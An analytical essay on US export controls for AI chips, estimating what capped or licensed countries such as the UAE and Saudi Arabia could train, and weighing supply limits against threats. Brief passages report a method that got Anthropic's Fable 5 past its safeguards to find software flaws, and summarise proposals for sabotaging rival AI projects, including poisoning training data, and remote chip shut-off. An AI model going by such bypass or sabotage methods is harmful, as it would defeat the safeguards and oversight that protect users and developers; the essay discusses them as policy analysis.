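The size of a training run is the number of chips, multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that peak the run achieves, and its length in seconds. For 50,000 H100s at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 35 per cent of peak, and 90 days (7.78 million seconds):

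50,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations

In mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power in AI, published estimates of the number of operations used to train leading models. The estimates were 2.1 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4, 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5, 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3. A country that pooled its whole quota in one cluster could therefore have performed six times as many operations in three months as were used to train GPT-4, and nearly as many as were used to train Opus 4.

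These estimates are rough and more than a year old. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch often infers it from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It labels its Opus 4 figure speculative. A later Epoch page still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Companies may have trained larger models since without disclosing it.

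The quota was generous by the standards of early 2025. Grok-3, released a month after the rule, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ operations. But buyers would have filled the quota over three years, and Epoch finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If it kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, leading runs would reach about 2.8 × 10²⁸ operations by the end of 2027, some 200 times what a 90-day run on the quota's chips could perform.

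The result also depends on how well and how long the cluster runs:

| Assumptions for one Tier 2 quota | Operations |
|---|---|
| 25 per cent of peak, 90 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 35 per cent, 90 days | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 50 per cent, 90 days | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 35 per cent, 180 days | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 50 per cent, 180 days | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 35 per cent, 90 days, quota doubled by a government agreement | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

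Newer chips add little to what a developer can do under the quota, because BIS set it in TPP. The 22,000 B200s that would fill the quota perform as many 16-bit operations a second as 50,000 H100s, though they are easier to use well because the developer has fewer machines to connect. A developer gains more by training with 8-bit numbers, if it can. TPP gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one, so the same quota allows twice as many. DeepSeek trained much of its V3 model that way in 2024.

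A single run is also a poor measure of what a developer needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading laboratories were using at the end of 2025. The estimates range from 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, to 1.74 million for OpenAI. The quota for a whole country would have been 8 per cent of SpaceXAI's total and 3 per cent of OpenAI's.

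OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers. Epoch had earlier estimated that in 2024, most of the compute OpenAI did not use for customers went to experiments rather than final training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* reports that other companies also test training recipes before committing to an expensive run. A capped developer could have completed one very large run but few of the experiments that make such a run worth doing. The quota was therefore much tighter than the calculation for one run suggests.

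### The quantities licensed in the Gulf

The same assumptions, 35 per cent of peak for 90 days, give these results for the chips that Washington has licensed or reportedly promised to Gulf buyers:

| Stock of chips | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licensed chips in the UAE, to September 2025 | 26,000 | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |
| G42's allowance of November 2025, or Humain's | at least 80,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
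| G42's reported share of one year's Emirati imports | 228,000 | 6.1 × 10²⁶ |
| American companies' reported share of the same year | 910,000 | 24 × 10²⁶ |

Either Gulf company could exceed Epoch's estimate of the training compute for Claude Opus 4 with its 2025 allowance, provided it put every chip into one cluster and served no customers. A year of G42's reported share would support a training run larger than Grok 4's. The licensed quantities are enough for a run of that size, so if the Gulf states fail to produce a frontier model, part of the reason must be who controls the chips, when they arrive and who knows how to use them. Humain, for example, has promised much of its capacity to tenants.

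### Allies without a limit

The January 2025 rule let companies in France, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada buy as many chips as they liked. Britain is an unusual case because Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London and was using about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, belongs to an American company. The clearest example of an independent entrant from an allied country is Mistral, in Paris.

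In October 2026 Mistral released Mistral Large 4. The model has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. Mistral trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, in its own European data centres, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. If each chip is as fast as a B200, then at 35 per cent of peak the run took:

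4,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 5.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is less than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Better methods evidently explain most of the difference in quality between the two models.

Mistral published the weights later in October, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It reported a score of 19.7 per cent, the highest of any open-weight model, on a private test of whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's code. On Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, it tied with GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model. In blind comparisons by Surge, a data company, human graders preferred Mistral's code to that of three Chinese open-weight rivals, but they preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Mistral's on 78 per cent of prompts. Mistral chose which results to publish, so the loss to Opus is stronger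 evidence than the favourable results. On this evidence, France has a developer close to the best open-weight models and some way behind the best closed ones.

Mistral could have trained the same model without France's Tier 1 status. Its 4,000 B200s amount to 144 million TPP, less than a fifth of the quota for a Tier 2 country such as Poland. The quota would have begun to matter as Mistral expanded. Nvidia says that Mistral's site near Paris has 18,000 GB200s in operation, which would take up about four fifths of a country quota. Mistral also plans 200 megawatts of capacity across Europe by 2027, more than four times the 44 megawatts at that site, and 1 gigawatt by 2030, according to VentureBeat. To expand that far in a Tier 2 country, it would have needed validated status, which was itself capped at 320,000 H100s in 2027.

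The rule would therefore have constrained the capped countries' next generation of models more than their current one. It did not constrain the country where the most successful independent Western developer outside the United States was already working.

### What Gulf developers have built

In September 2026 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state university in Abu Dhabi, released K2 Horizon, a family of six language models. The National's *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (2026) reports that the university published the models' weights, code, training data and methods. It also reports that the university's Institute of Foundation Models, which built them, has a research laboratory in Silicon Valley.

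The largest model has 375 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for each token. According to *Jais 3* (2026), the institute pretrained it on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations for each active parameter and token:

6 × 23 billion × 15.1 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations

This training run would take ten weeks on a thousand H100s and about a day and a half on a full Tier 2 quota. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about as many tokens but took eighteen times as much computation, because all its parameters are active for every token.

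The main Gulf models compare as follows. The operation counts are estimates from model size and training data, and they leave out experiments:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B, 2023 | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 180 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-65B, 2024 | MBZUAI and partners | 65 billion | 0.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Metabrain, 2024 | Aramco, Saudi Arabia | 250 billion | 11 × 10²⁴ |
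| K2 Horizon, 2026 | MBZUAI | 375 billion, 23 billion active | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| HUMAIN-M3, 2026 | MiniMax, for Humain | 428 billion | at most 2.6 × 10²⁴, for the Arabic training only |

Epoch calls its figure for Metabrain imprecise. Aramco built that model for its own use, so outsiders have had little chance to test it. According to GCC AI Research's *Large language model K2-65B launches globally*, MBZUAI and its partners trained K2-65B on only 480 A100s, about 150 H100-equivalents.

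Independent scores for K2 Horizon conflict. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave the largest version 47 points on its Intelligence Index on the day of release, 30 more than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis' own page on the model, *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, gives 31, against a median of 18 for comparable models. The two scores most likely come from different versions of the index.

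Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the index's tests again in October. On the new version, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57, and Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Neither of K2 Horizon's scores is on this scale. The university compares K2 Horizon with leading open-weight models, the best of which trails the frontier by 12 points. If K2 Horizon's lower score is the more current one, it is well behind those models too.

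Saudi Arabia has made less progress. Humain's best model came from MiniMax, a Chinese company, and its high average score was on Arabic tests, which are a poor guide to ability in programming or science. Neither country has achieved frontier entry under any reasonable definition.

### Chips, people, data or money

Money is the least likely obstacle. Renting 50,000 H100s for a 90-day run would cost about $216 million, assuming $2 an hour per chip. A Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain more than that for 25 megawatts of chips.

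Data does not seem to be the deciding constraint either. K2 Horizon's 15 trillion training tokens match the amount that leading models seemed to use in early 2025, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). High-quality Arabic text is scarcer. Only about 7 per cent of K2 Horizon's training mixture was in languages other than English, spread across 17 languages, of which Arabic had the second-largest share. This scarcity affects how well a model serves Gulf users more than whether it reaches the frontier.

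The evidence on people is stronger, starting with Humain's decision to hire MiniMax for a project that needed few chips. MBZUAI built its models from scratch but borrowed much of their design. *K2-Horizon* (2026) says that three of the models copy the dimensions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and that the two largest follow a DeepSeek design, with three new components from the institute. Borrowing published designs is normal, but it shows where the ideas came from. Mistral's science team grew from three researchers to about 300, according to Franzen. MBZUAI's Silicon Valley laboratory suggests that it could not find enough such researchers in Abu Dhabi.

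Chips probably mattered too, especially for timing. The first Nvidia shipments under the new Emirati arrangement arrived in May 2026, four months before the university released K2 Horizon, so it must have done much of the preparation without them. G42's chip allowance also doesn't belong to the university. More chips would have let the institute run more experiments, but nobody outside knows how many runs it gave up for lack of them. The institute also may not have put all its resources into catching up with OpenAI, since it designed one of the six models to run on a watch.

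### Cheaper training

The computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, according to research that Egan cites. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 23 in three years. Training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so on this trend training an equally good model three years later would take about 9 × 10²³. The 1,700 H100s that the January 2025 rule let any Tier 2 buyer import each year without a licence could perform that many operations in under three weeks.

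A fixed quota therefore cannot keep a country from any particular ability for long. It can only keep the country behind the leaders, who also benefit from better methods. The lag is possible to estimate. If the leaders' runs grow fivefold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold a year (a halving every eight months), then the effective size of their runs grows about 14-fold a year. A developer with a twenty-fifth of the leaders' computing power, using the same methods, would be behind by:

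log 25 ÷ log 14 ≈ 1.2 years

A developer with a quarter of the leaders' computing power would be about six months behind. This estimate assumes that new methods reach all developers at once and that developers differ only in computing power. Secrecy and missing expertise would lengthen the lag. The lag would also be longer if the leaders' training runs stopped growing, as the public record since Grok 4 would suggest if it were complete. If only methods kept improving, a developer with a twenty-fifth of the leaders' computing power would be about 3.1 years behind.

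Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) argue in *Silent Saboteurs* that efficient methods complement large amounts of computing power rather than replace it, because the leaders use the same methods to build bigger models. They were writing after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, which came out days after the Diffusion Rule at about 4 per cent of the price OpenAI charged for a comparable model. Their argument is convincing about who leads, but less reassuring for a government worried about what a follower can do.

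Caputo questions the assumption behind the rule's quotas and its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is that a model's ability comes mainly from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. In early 2025 several companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest pretraining runs and were turning to models that reason at length before answering. Later evidence partly supports him. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Transformer reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals despite its very large pretraining run.

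Reasoning models also need many chips, both for training on practice problems and for answering queries. But a developer can split this work across separate clusters much more easily than pretraining, because each machine can work on different problems. This weakens the assumption that thirty unconnected clusters were harmless, which was behind BIS's exception for small orders.

### Building on somebody else's model

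A country can also skip pretraining by starting from published weights. Jais 3, an Arabic model released in November 2026, was built from K2 Horizon and averages 9 to 35 points higher than it on Arabic tests, depending on model size. Any other country could do the same for its own language. The model card for IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8* gives instructions for running the largest version on eight chips, which fit in one server.

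This route gives a country a useful model but does not put it at the frontier. Artificial Analysis found that the gap between the best closed and open-weight models had widened from 3 points to 12 on its new index, though some of the increase may come from the change of tests. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested the cyber abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3, then about to become the strongest open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models succeeded in about 20. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. Even so, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and countries do not need Washington's permission to use it.

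A developer that starts from published weights also learns less about pretraining and depends on others to publish the next model. Chinese companies now lead in open weights, so a middle power that the United States denies chips may end up building on Chinese models.

*Who Does Withholding Delay* (Commey, 2026) is about withholding AI models, but its reasoning also applies to chips. The paper assumes that each route to a capability has a constant yearly rate of success. If the routes are independent, their rates add, and the average wait is one divided by the sum. Suppose a country can buy chips, rent them or adapt an open model, and each route has a rate of 0.3 a year. The average wait is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1 years. If Washington blocks purchases, the wait rises to 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 years. If buying were the only route, blocking it would stop the country altogether.

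The rates in this example are invented, and the routes are not really independent, because the United States can act against buying and renting at the same time. The three routes also have different results, since adapting a model does not give a country the ability to train the next one. The example still shows why the same limit can be severe for one country and trivial for another.

### Renting abroad

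Renting chips does not in itself put a developer at a disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch, and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. BIS never enforced the January 2025 limits on renting to companies from Tier 2 countries, and its November 2026 rule covers only customers from China and other embargoed countries. A Saudi or Indian developer can therefore rent 50,000 H100s in France if it can find a provider with that many available.

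A provider with enough chips to rent out is hard to find, because the largest American developers have reserved a great deal of capacity. The provider can also end the contract, or its government can order it to. Renting is enough for one training run, but it is a considerable risk for a country that wants lasting control over its models.

### Chinese chips

A buyer that Washington refuses might turn to Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. The following month, the press reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not completed a sale. Chinese output has probably grown since then.

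Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, performs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That gives it a TPP of about 12,800, four fifths of an H100's. Matching one Tier 2 quota would have taken about 62,000 of them, nearly a third of the most Kessler thought Huawei could make in a year. The specifications Huawei announced in September 2025 for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, imply a TPP of about 8,000, less than a quarter of the B200's. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together, which uses more electricity, but a Gulf state could supply that more easily than most countries.

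The bottleneck was in manufacturing. Goujon and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, had raised the share of working Ascend chips on its production line from 20 to 40 per cent in about a year. They also point out that Huawei relied on high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, and that it had months to stockpile this memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024.

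As long as China cannot meet its own demand for chips, it has few to export, and the American limits remain effective. That could change within a few years. For now, promises from Gulf companies matter as much as the shortage. G42 and Humain have both agreed not to buy from Huawei, and a company that broke its promise would trade its supply of Nvidia chips for a much smaller supply of slower ones.

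### What would count as evidence

A country's lack of a frontier model does not by itself show that chip limits worked, since most countries would not have one anyway. An observer would need signs that the country, or a company in it, would have gone further without the limits.

BIS planned to publish how much of each country's quota remained. A used-up quota with applicants still waiting would have shown that the cap was binding. Developers might also have cancelled training runs, shrunk them or moved them abroad because they lacked a licence, and their contracts or accounts might have recorded this. Comparing a capped country with a similar uncapped one, such as Switzerland with Norway, would have been fairer, particularly if the capped country had fallen behind only after 2025. Anyone could also test BIS's aim of keeping approved national operators about 12 months behind the leaders by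 comparing the best model trained in a Tier 2 country with the best model in the world a year earlier, on a scale that stays the same over time. Artificial Analysis launched an index of that kind in October 2026.

None of this evidence exists for the January 2025 caps because BIS suspended them two days before exporters had to comply, so no country filled its quota and no operator reached its limit.

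The licence requirement that BIS imposed on chip exports to the Gulf in October 2023 did take effect, and it is the nearest thing to a test outside China. At first sight it seems to have worked. The largest Emirati training run with a good estimate was Falcon 180B, from just before the requirement. Three years later, K2 Horizon used about half as much computation. Over the same period, the computation used in the largest known run grew more than twentyfold, from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

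Two comparisons weaken that conclusion. Epoch estimated that training Mistral Large 2, from 2024, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so Mistral's flagship runs did not grow either, although it faced no American licence requirement. Aramco trained Metabrain, the largest of the Gulf models by computation, after the licence requirement began. Training methods that use only some of a model's parameters at a time would have held down the totals with or without export controls.

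China provides firmer evidence that a chip shortage can hurt a capable developer. Egan quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money was never the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Yet DeepSeek released R1 just over four months after OpenAI's comparable model, so the controls raised its costs without keeping it far from the frontier. A middle power would have fewer experienced engineers and no chip industry of its own, so the same controls might hold it back for longer.

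The period after the limits were lifted may be better evidence of their effect than the short period when they existed on paper. Since July 2026 G42 has been able to import chips without a licence or a published cap. If Emirati training runs grow from 10²⁴ operations towards 10²⁶ over the next two years with similar staff and funding, a lack of chips probably held them back before. If G42 fills its data centres with chips and the runs stay small, the limits were probably not the main obstacle.

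## Judging whether limits on supply can replace threats

If G42's training runs grow towards the frontier, Washington could refuse it more chips or threaten the UAE with some other harm. So far Washington has relied on its control of chip supply. The best-known argument for threats, however, is about the contest between the United States and China.

### Sabotage for rivals, chip controls for terrorists

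Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power will let a rival build an AI system strong enough to dominate it. The rival could use the system to dictate terms, or lose control of it and endanger everybody. Other governments would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expects sabotage will not start one. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

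A government can escalate from spying on developers' phones and office chats to blackmailing insiders into corrupting the training data, and then to attacking a data centre's cooling and power supply through its computers. As a last resort, it can fire missiles at the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think the target could do little to protect itself. Burying a large data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and insiders and hackers would still be a danger.

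Covert sabotage cannot deter a government that never notices it, and it can be hard to notice because training runs often go wrong on their own. In Snyder's terms, secret sabotage is denial by force, because it makes a project fail without discouraging anyone from starting another. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want all sides to know in advance that the others are ready to sabotage, and to agree on which projects would provoke it.

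They recommend chip controls against terrorist groups and "small pariah states", which they consider too unpredictable to deter. Sellers would apply for licences that name the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could earn exemptions if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would check stocks, and the chips would report their location and stop working without periodic authorisation.

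A middle power such as the UAE, India or France fits neither group. An Emirati model a year behind the leaders would not let Abu Dhabi dominate anyone, so sabotage would be disproportionate. It would also destroy American property, since American companies are due to own most of the chips on the Abu Dhabi campus. The UAE is not a pariah either, and under the licensing scheme it would be an ordinary buyer whose chips the seller had to be able to locate. The only proposed measure that could restrain such a buyer's training is firmware that stops chips from joining a larger cluster, or from training at all, without permission.

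The threat-based argument gives one reason to keep the number of frontier states small. Each pair of rivals has to watch each other's projects and understand each other's limits, and the number of pairs rises from one with two states to fifteen with six. An advocate of sabotage threats between superpowers could therefore favour chip limits for everyone else, to keep the standoff manageable.

No government appears to have publicly threatened to attack or sabotage a middle power's AI project to keep it from the frontier. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the UAE came during a war with the United States. The penalties that BIS mentioned in November 2026 are for countries that tolerate Chinese evasion, not for countries that train their own models on chips they bought legally. Governments may have made threats in private, but nobody can say from experience whether such a threat would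 work.

### Chip access as reward and penalty

The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposed a milder kind of pressure, in which chips are both the reward and the penalty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) takes as its models the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

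Belfield's scheme would grow in stages. Governments would first require companies to report training runs above a threshold, currently 10²⁶ operations. Later, they would also require companies to protect the weights, admit auditors and share safety tests. An International AI Agency would then check each country's rules against a common standard. Finally, under a "Secure Chips Agreement", states without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Governments would enforce this by numbering each chip, recording its owners in a registry and auditing sites at random. He expects the work to take years or decades.

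The American deals with the Gulf also attach conditions to chip supply, but Washington asked G42 to give up its Chinese partners and suppliers, whereas Belfield would ask a country to make its training runs visible and safe. Under his scheme, the UAE could train a frontier model once certified. Such an agreement would regulate entry into frontier AI development, and a government that wants to prevent entry would need a further condition.

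He also has a proposal more directly relevant to prevention, in which the United States and its allies would run the largest training projects together in a few heavily guarded facilities. Each member would get a share in a frontier model without building one alone, which is a better offer than hosting someone else's data centre. He argues that a joint project could be more legitimate than one run by a single state or a technology company. But a middle power would still have to trust its partners not to exclude it later.

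Belfield's argument depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress. He says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large clusters unnecessary. His assumption fits the race for first place better than it fits a follower that only wants to match last year's models.

### A small model of the choice

A simple inequality shows how supply and threats interact. Suppose a state tries to enter the frontier if

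pV − C − qD > A

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V the value of success, C the cost, q the chance of punishment and D the damage it does. A is the value of conditional access, which the state gets if it accepts American terms and does not enter. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of any real country. V is 100 and A is 15 throughout.

| Situation | p | C | pV − C | Enters without a threat? | qD that would stop it | A that would stop it |
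|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits on chips | 0.6 | 20 | 40 | Yes | 25 | 40 |
| Limits that hold | 0.2 | 30 | −10 | No | None needed | Any |
| Limits, but another supplier | 0.45 | 25 | 20 | Yes | 5 | 20 |

Without supply limits, entering is worth 40 to the state and accepting the American offer is worth 15, so it enters. If the limits hold, they lower its chance of success and raise its costs enough to make entering a loss, so it would stay out even if Washington offered nothing. If another supplier, such as Huawei, partly restores its chance of success, entering is worth 20, and the state enters unless the expected punishment reaches 5 or the American offer rises to 20.

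Even leaky limits reduce the threat needed. An expected punishment of 5 would have the same effect as one of 25 without limits. In this example, limits and threats are partial substitutes, and a government can spend a little more on either one.

Punishment also requires Washington both to notice the attempt and to be willing to act. Suppose it would notice a large training run 80 per cent of the time but punish a partner in only one of every eight cases it noticed. Then q is 0.1, and the damage has to reach 50, half of what a frontier model is worth to the state, for qD to equal 5. If Washington were certain to act on what it noticed, damage of 6.25 would be enough. Belfield's audits would help Washington notice, but willingness is the harder problem when the offender hosts American companies and has promised to invest a trillion dollars in the United States.

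Sabotage affects the inequality differently, by lowering p, the state's chance of success. In the case with another supplier, the state stops trying once p falls from 0.45 to 0.40. A one-in-nine chance that sabotage wrecks the project would be enough. This figure is small because the state in the example is already close to giving up. Deterring a richer or more determined state would take a higher chance of sabotage.

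The inequality assumes that a state loses its access if it enters. If it can enter and keep its access, A cancels out, and the state enters whenever pV − C − qD is positive. This is close to the UAE's position, because BIS has published no condition that stops G42 from training a frontier model on the chips it imports. Those chips also raise p and lower C. Generous access gives Abu Dhabi the means to enter and a reason to stay friendly with Washington, but no published condition gives it a reason to stay out.

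### What a supplier can take back

Supporters of exports often say that selling chips gives Washington influence, but some of that influence ends once the chips are delivered. Suppose a country is due to receive 100,000 chips a year for three years. If Washington stops sales after the first delivery, the country keeps 100,000 chips and loses the other 200,000. After the third delivery, the country has all 300,000, and Washington can withhold only sales it has not yet promised.

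The pressure therefore lies in what the country still needs. The table gives rough judgements about each kind of supply:

| What Washington withdraws | When the country feels it | What the country keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Future chips | After a year or two | Every chip already delivered |
| Repairs, parts and software updates | Over months, as machines fail | Working machines, and broken ones for parts |
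| Rented computing power | Within days or at the end of a contract | Weights it has already copied |
| Access to hosted models | Within hours | Its own models and any published weights it has downloaded |

Withholding new chips hurts a country most when it wants to keep up with the leaders. If leading training runs kept growing fivefold a year, a stock of chips that could match today's largest run would supply only a fifth of the computing power used in next year's largest run, and a twenty-fifth the year after. A country that wanted only one good model could finish training it on its existing chips before the shortage mattered.

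Firmware could give Washington control over chips after delivery. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips could require a regular signature from the supplier to keep running, which would let them be disabled remotely, much as a phone maker can disable a stolen phone. Nvidia opposes remote shut-off, and the stronger this control is, the more reason a government worried about foreign control would have to prefer a slower Chinese chip that only it could turn off.

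Stopping all deliveries to the UAE would also hurt the United States, because it would strand American cloud companies that have built there. Refusing only G42 would do less damage, and BIS could do that by letting G42's approval lapse in April 2027. Supply pressure has worked on G42 before, when it turned away from Huawei. In that case Washington was withholding chips that G42 did not yet have, and a seller has the most leverage before delivery.

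### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 governments saw how quickly the United States could withdraw a hosted AI model. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber-security partners. At 5.21 pm Washington time on 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on its staff.

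Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributed the order only to "the US government". Kahn (2026) reported that night that it came from the Commerce Department, and Graylin and Rosenwasser say the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it. The bureau that licenses chips for G42 and Humain had therefore also cut off access to Fable 5. Rozenshtein notes that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

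The dispute was about safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that it should have declined to look for. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says several weaker models could find the same ones. Sacks and Anthropic are both interested parties.

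On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the change. Most foreign users had been without the model for nineteen days.

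The order was powerful but badly suited to bargaining. It reached users within hours, and it hurt an American company, so foreign governments could not assume that commercial interests would restrain Washington. But a threat works only if its target knows what to do to avoid the harm, and Washington wanted something from Anthropic, not from France, India or the UAE. Foreign governments could not end the cut-off by giving way, and American customers lost access too.

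Washington could target a future order at particular countries. Anthropic shut everyone out because it could not check nationality quickly, but a developer can much more easily block accounts billed in a particular country. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. Officials could use an approval list to reward one country and exclude another. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Washington could then use access to get states to limit cooperation with China or buy American equipment.

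The legal basis for restricting remote use of AI models is uncertain. A user of a hosted model never receives its weights, and the government has not traditionally treated remote use of American software as an export. Rozenshtein thinks the government's case is strongest for controlling the weights themselves. Commerce could argue that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology, but a ban on all use would need more justification.

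### How allies responded

European governments asked for access to American AI models and also sought technology of their own. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron discussed ways for allies to use the best American models through "trusted partners" with other G7 leaders and technology executives at Evian on 17 June. The European Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier also appealed for access, telling Euronews (2026) that nobody could find "a more trusted partner than Europe". The G7 Research Group inferred from the list of executives at the Evian session that the other members wanted their own technology.

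Many politicians called for European models. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, who compared AI to electricity and warned that others could unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that unilateral control might give Washington more leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later.

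These statements show a stronger wish to enter, but are weak evidence of entry. The European Commission had announced its main response on 3 June, nine days before the cut-off. The package was meant to attract about €422 billion over ten years for chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. The Commission had not confirmed how to finance it, and only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong test of European control. Mistral was reportedly trying to raise $3.5 billion. The whole sum might pay for one cluster of 100,000 chips, which costs $3 billion to $5 billion by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures.

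Sandra Wachter at the University of Oxford suggested that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models and form alliances with like-minded countries instead of racing to the frontier. She doubted that closing the gap was worth the cost if the best American models were only a few percentage points better. A government that followed her advice would reduce its dependence on Washington without trying to build frontier models.

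The inequality helps separate these reactions. Suppose a state with another supplier expects a punishment of 6, which makes entry worth 14, just under the 15 it gets from access. If the cut-off makes it expect to lose a third of that access, the value of access, A, falls to 10 and the state enters. A state still stays out if the supply limits on it hold, because entry is then worth −10. Losing trust in the supplier matters most when a country already has another way to get chips.

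### What the nuclear record adds

Supporters of threats can point to an easily overlooked success in nuclear nonproliferation. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American sanctions rarely stopped a nuclear weapons programme once it was under way, but that the threat of them stopped many states from starting one. Congress made the threat credible in the late 1970s by passing laws that cut off aid to states that pursued the bomb. States that relied on the United States for trade or protection had the most to lose, and most of them did not pursue it. After that, only states with few such ties went ahead, so Washington ended up imposing sanctions on the governments least likely to care.

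Miller's point about dependence is the main one to carry over. The UAE and Saudi Arabia depend on Washington for chips, weapons and defence, so by his reasoning they are the kind of states that a threat of sanctions can deter. Such a threat would also be much milder than sabotage. In the mid-1970s the United States got South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plutonium-extraction plant by putting reactor finance and the alliance itself in question, without needing to threaten to bomb the plant.

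Miller's evidence also shows what AI policy lacks. The American laws identified the forbidden activity and the penalty in advance, and most countries had joined a treaty against building nuclear weapons. No middle power has made a comparable public promise about frontier models. Washington has not said how large a training run would be too large, and a state can approach the frontier gradually, with no single event like a bomb test to trigger a penalty. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* raises the NPT as a possible model for AI, but that treaty has a clear line between reactors and bombs.

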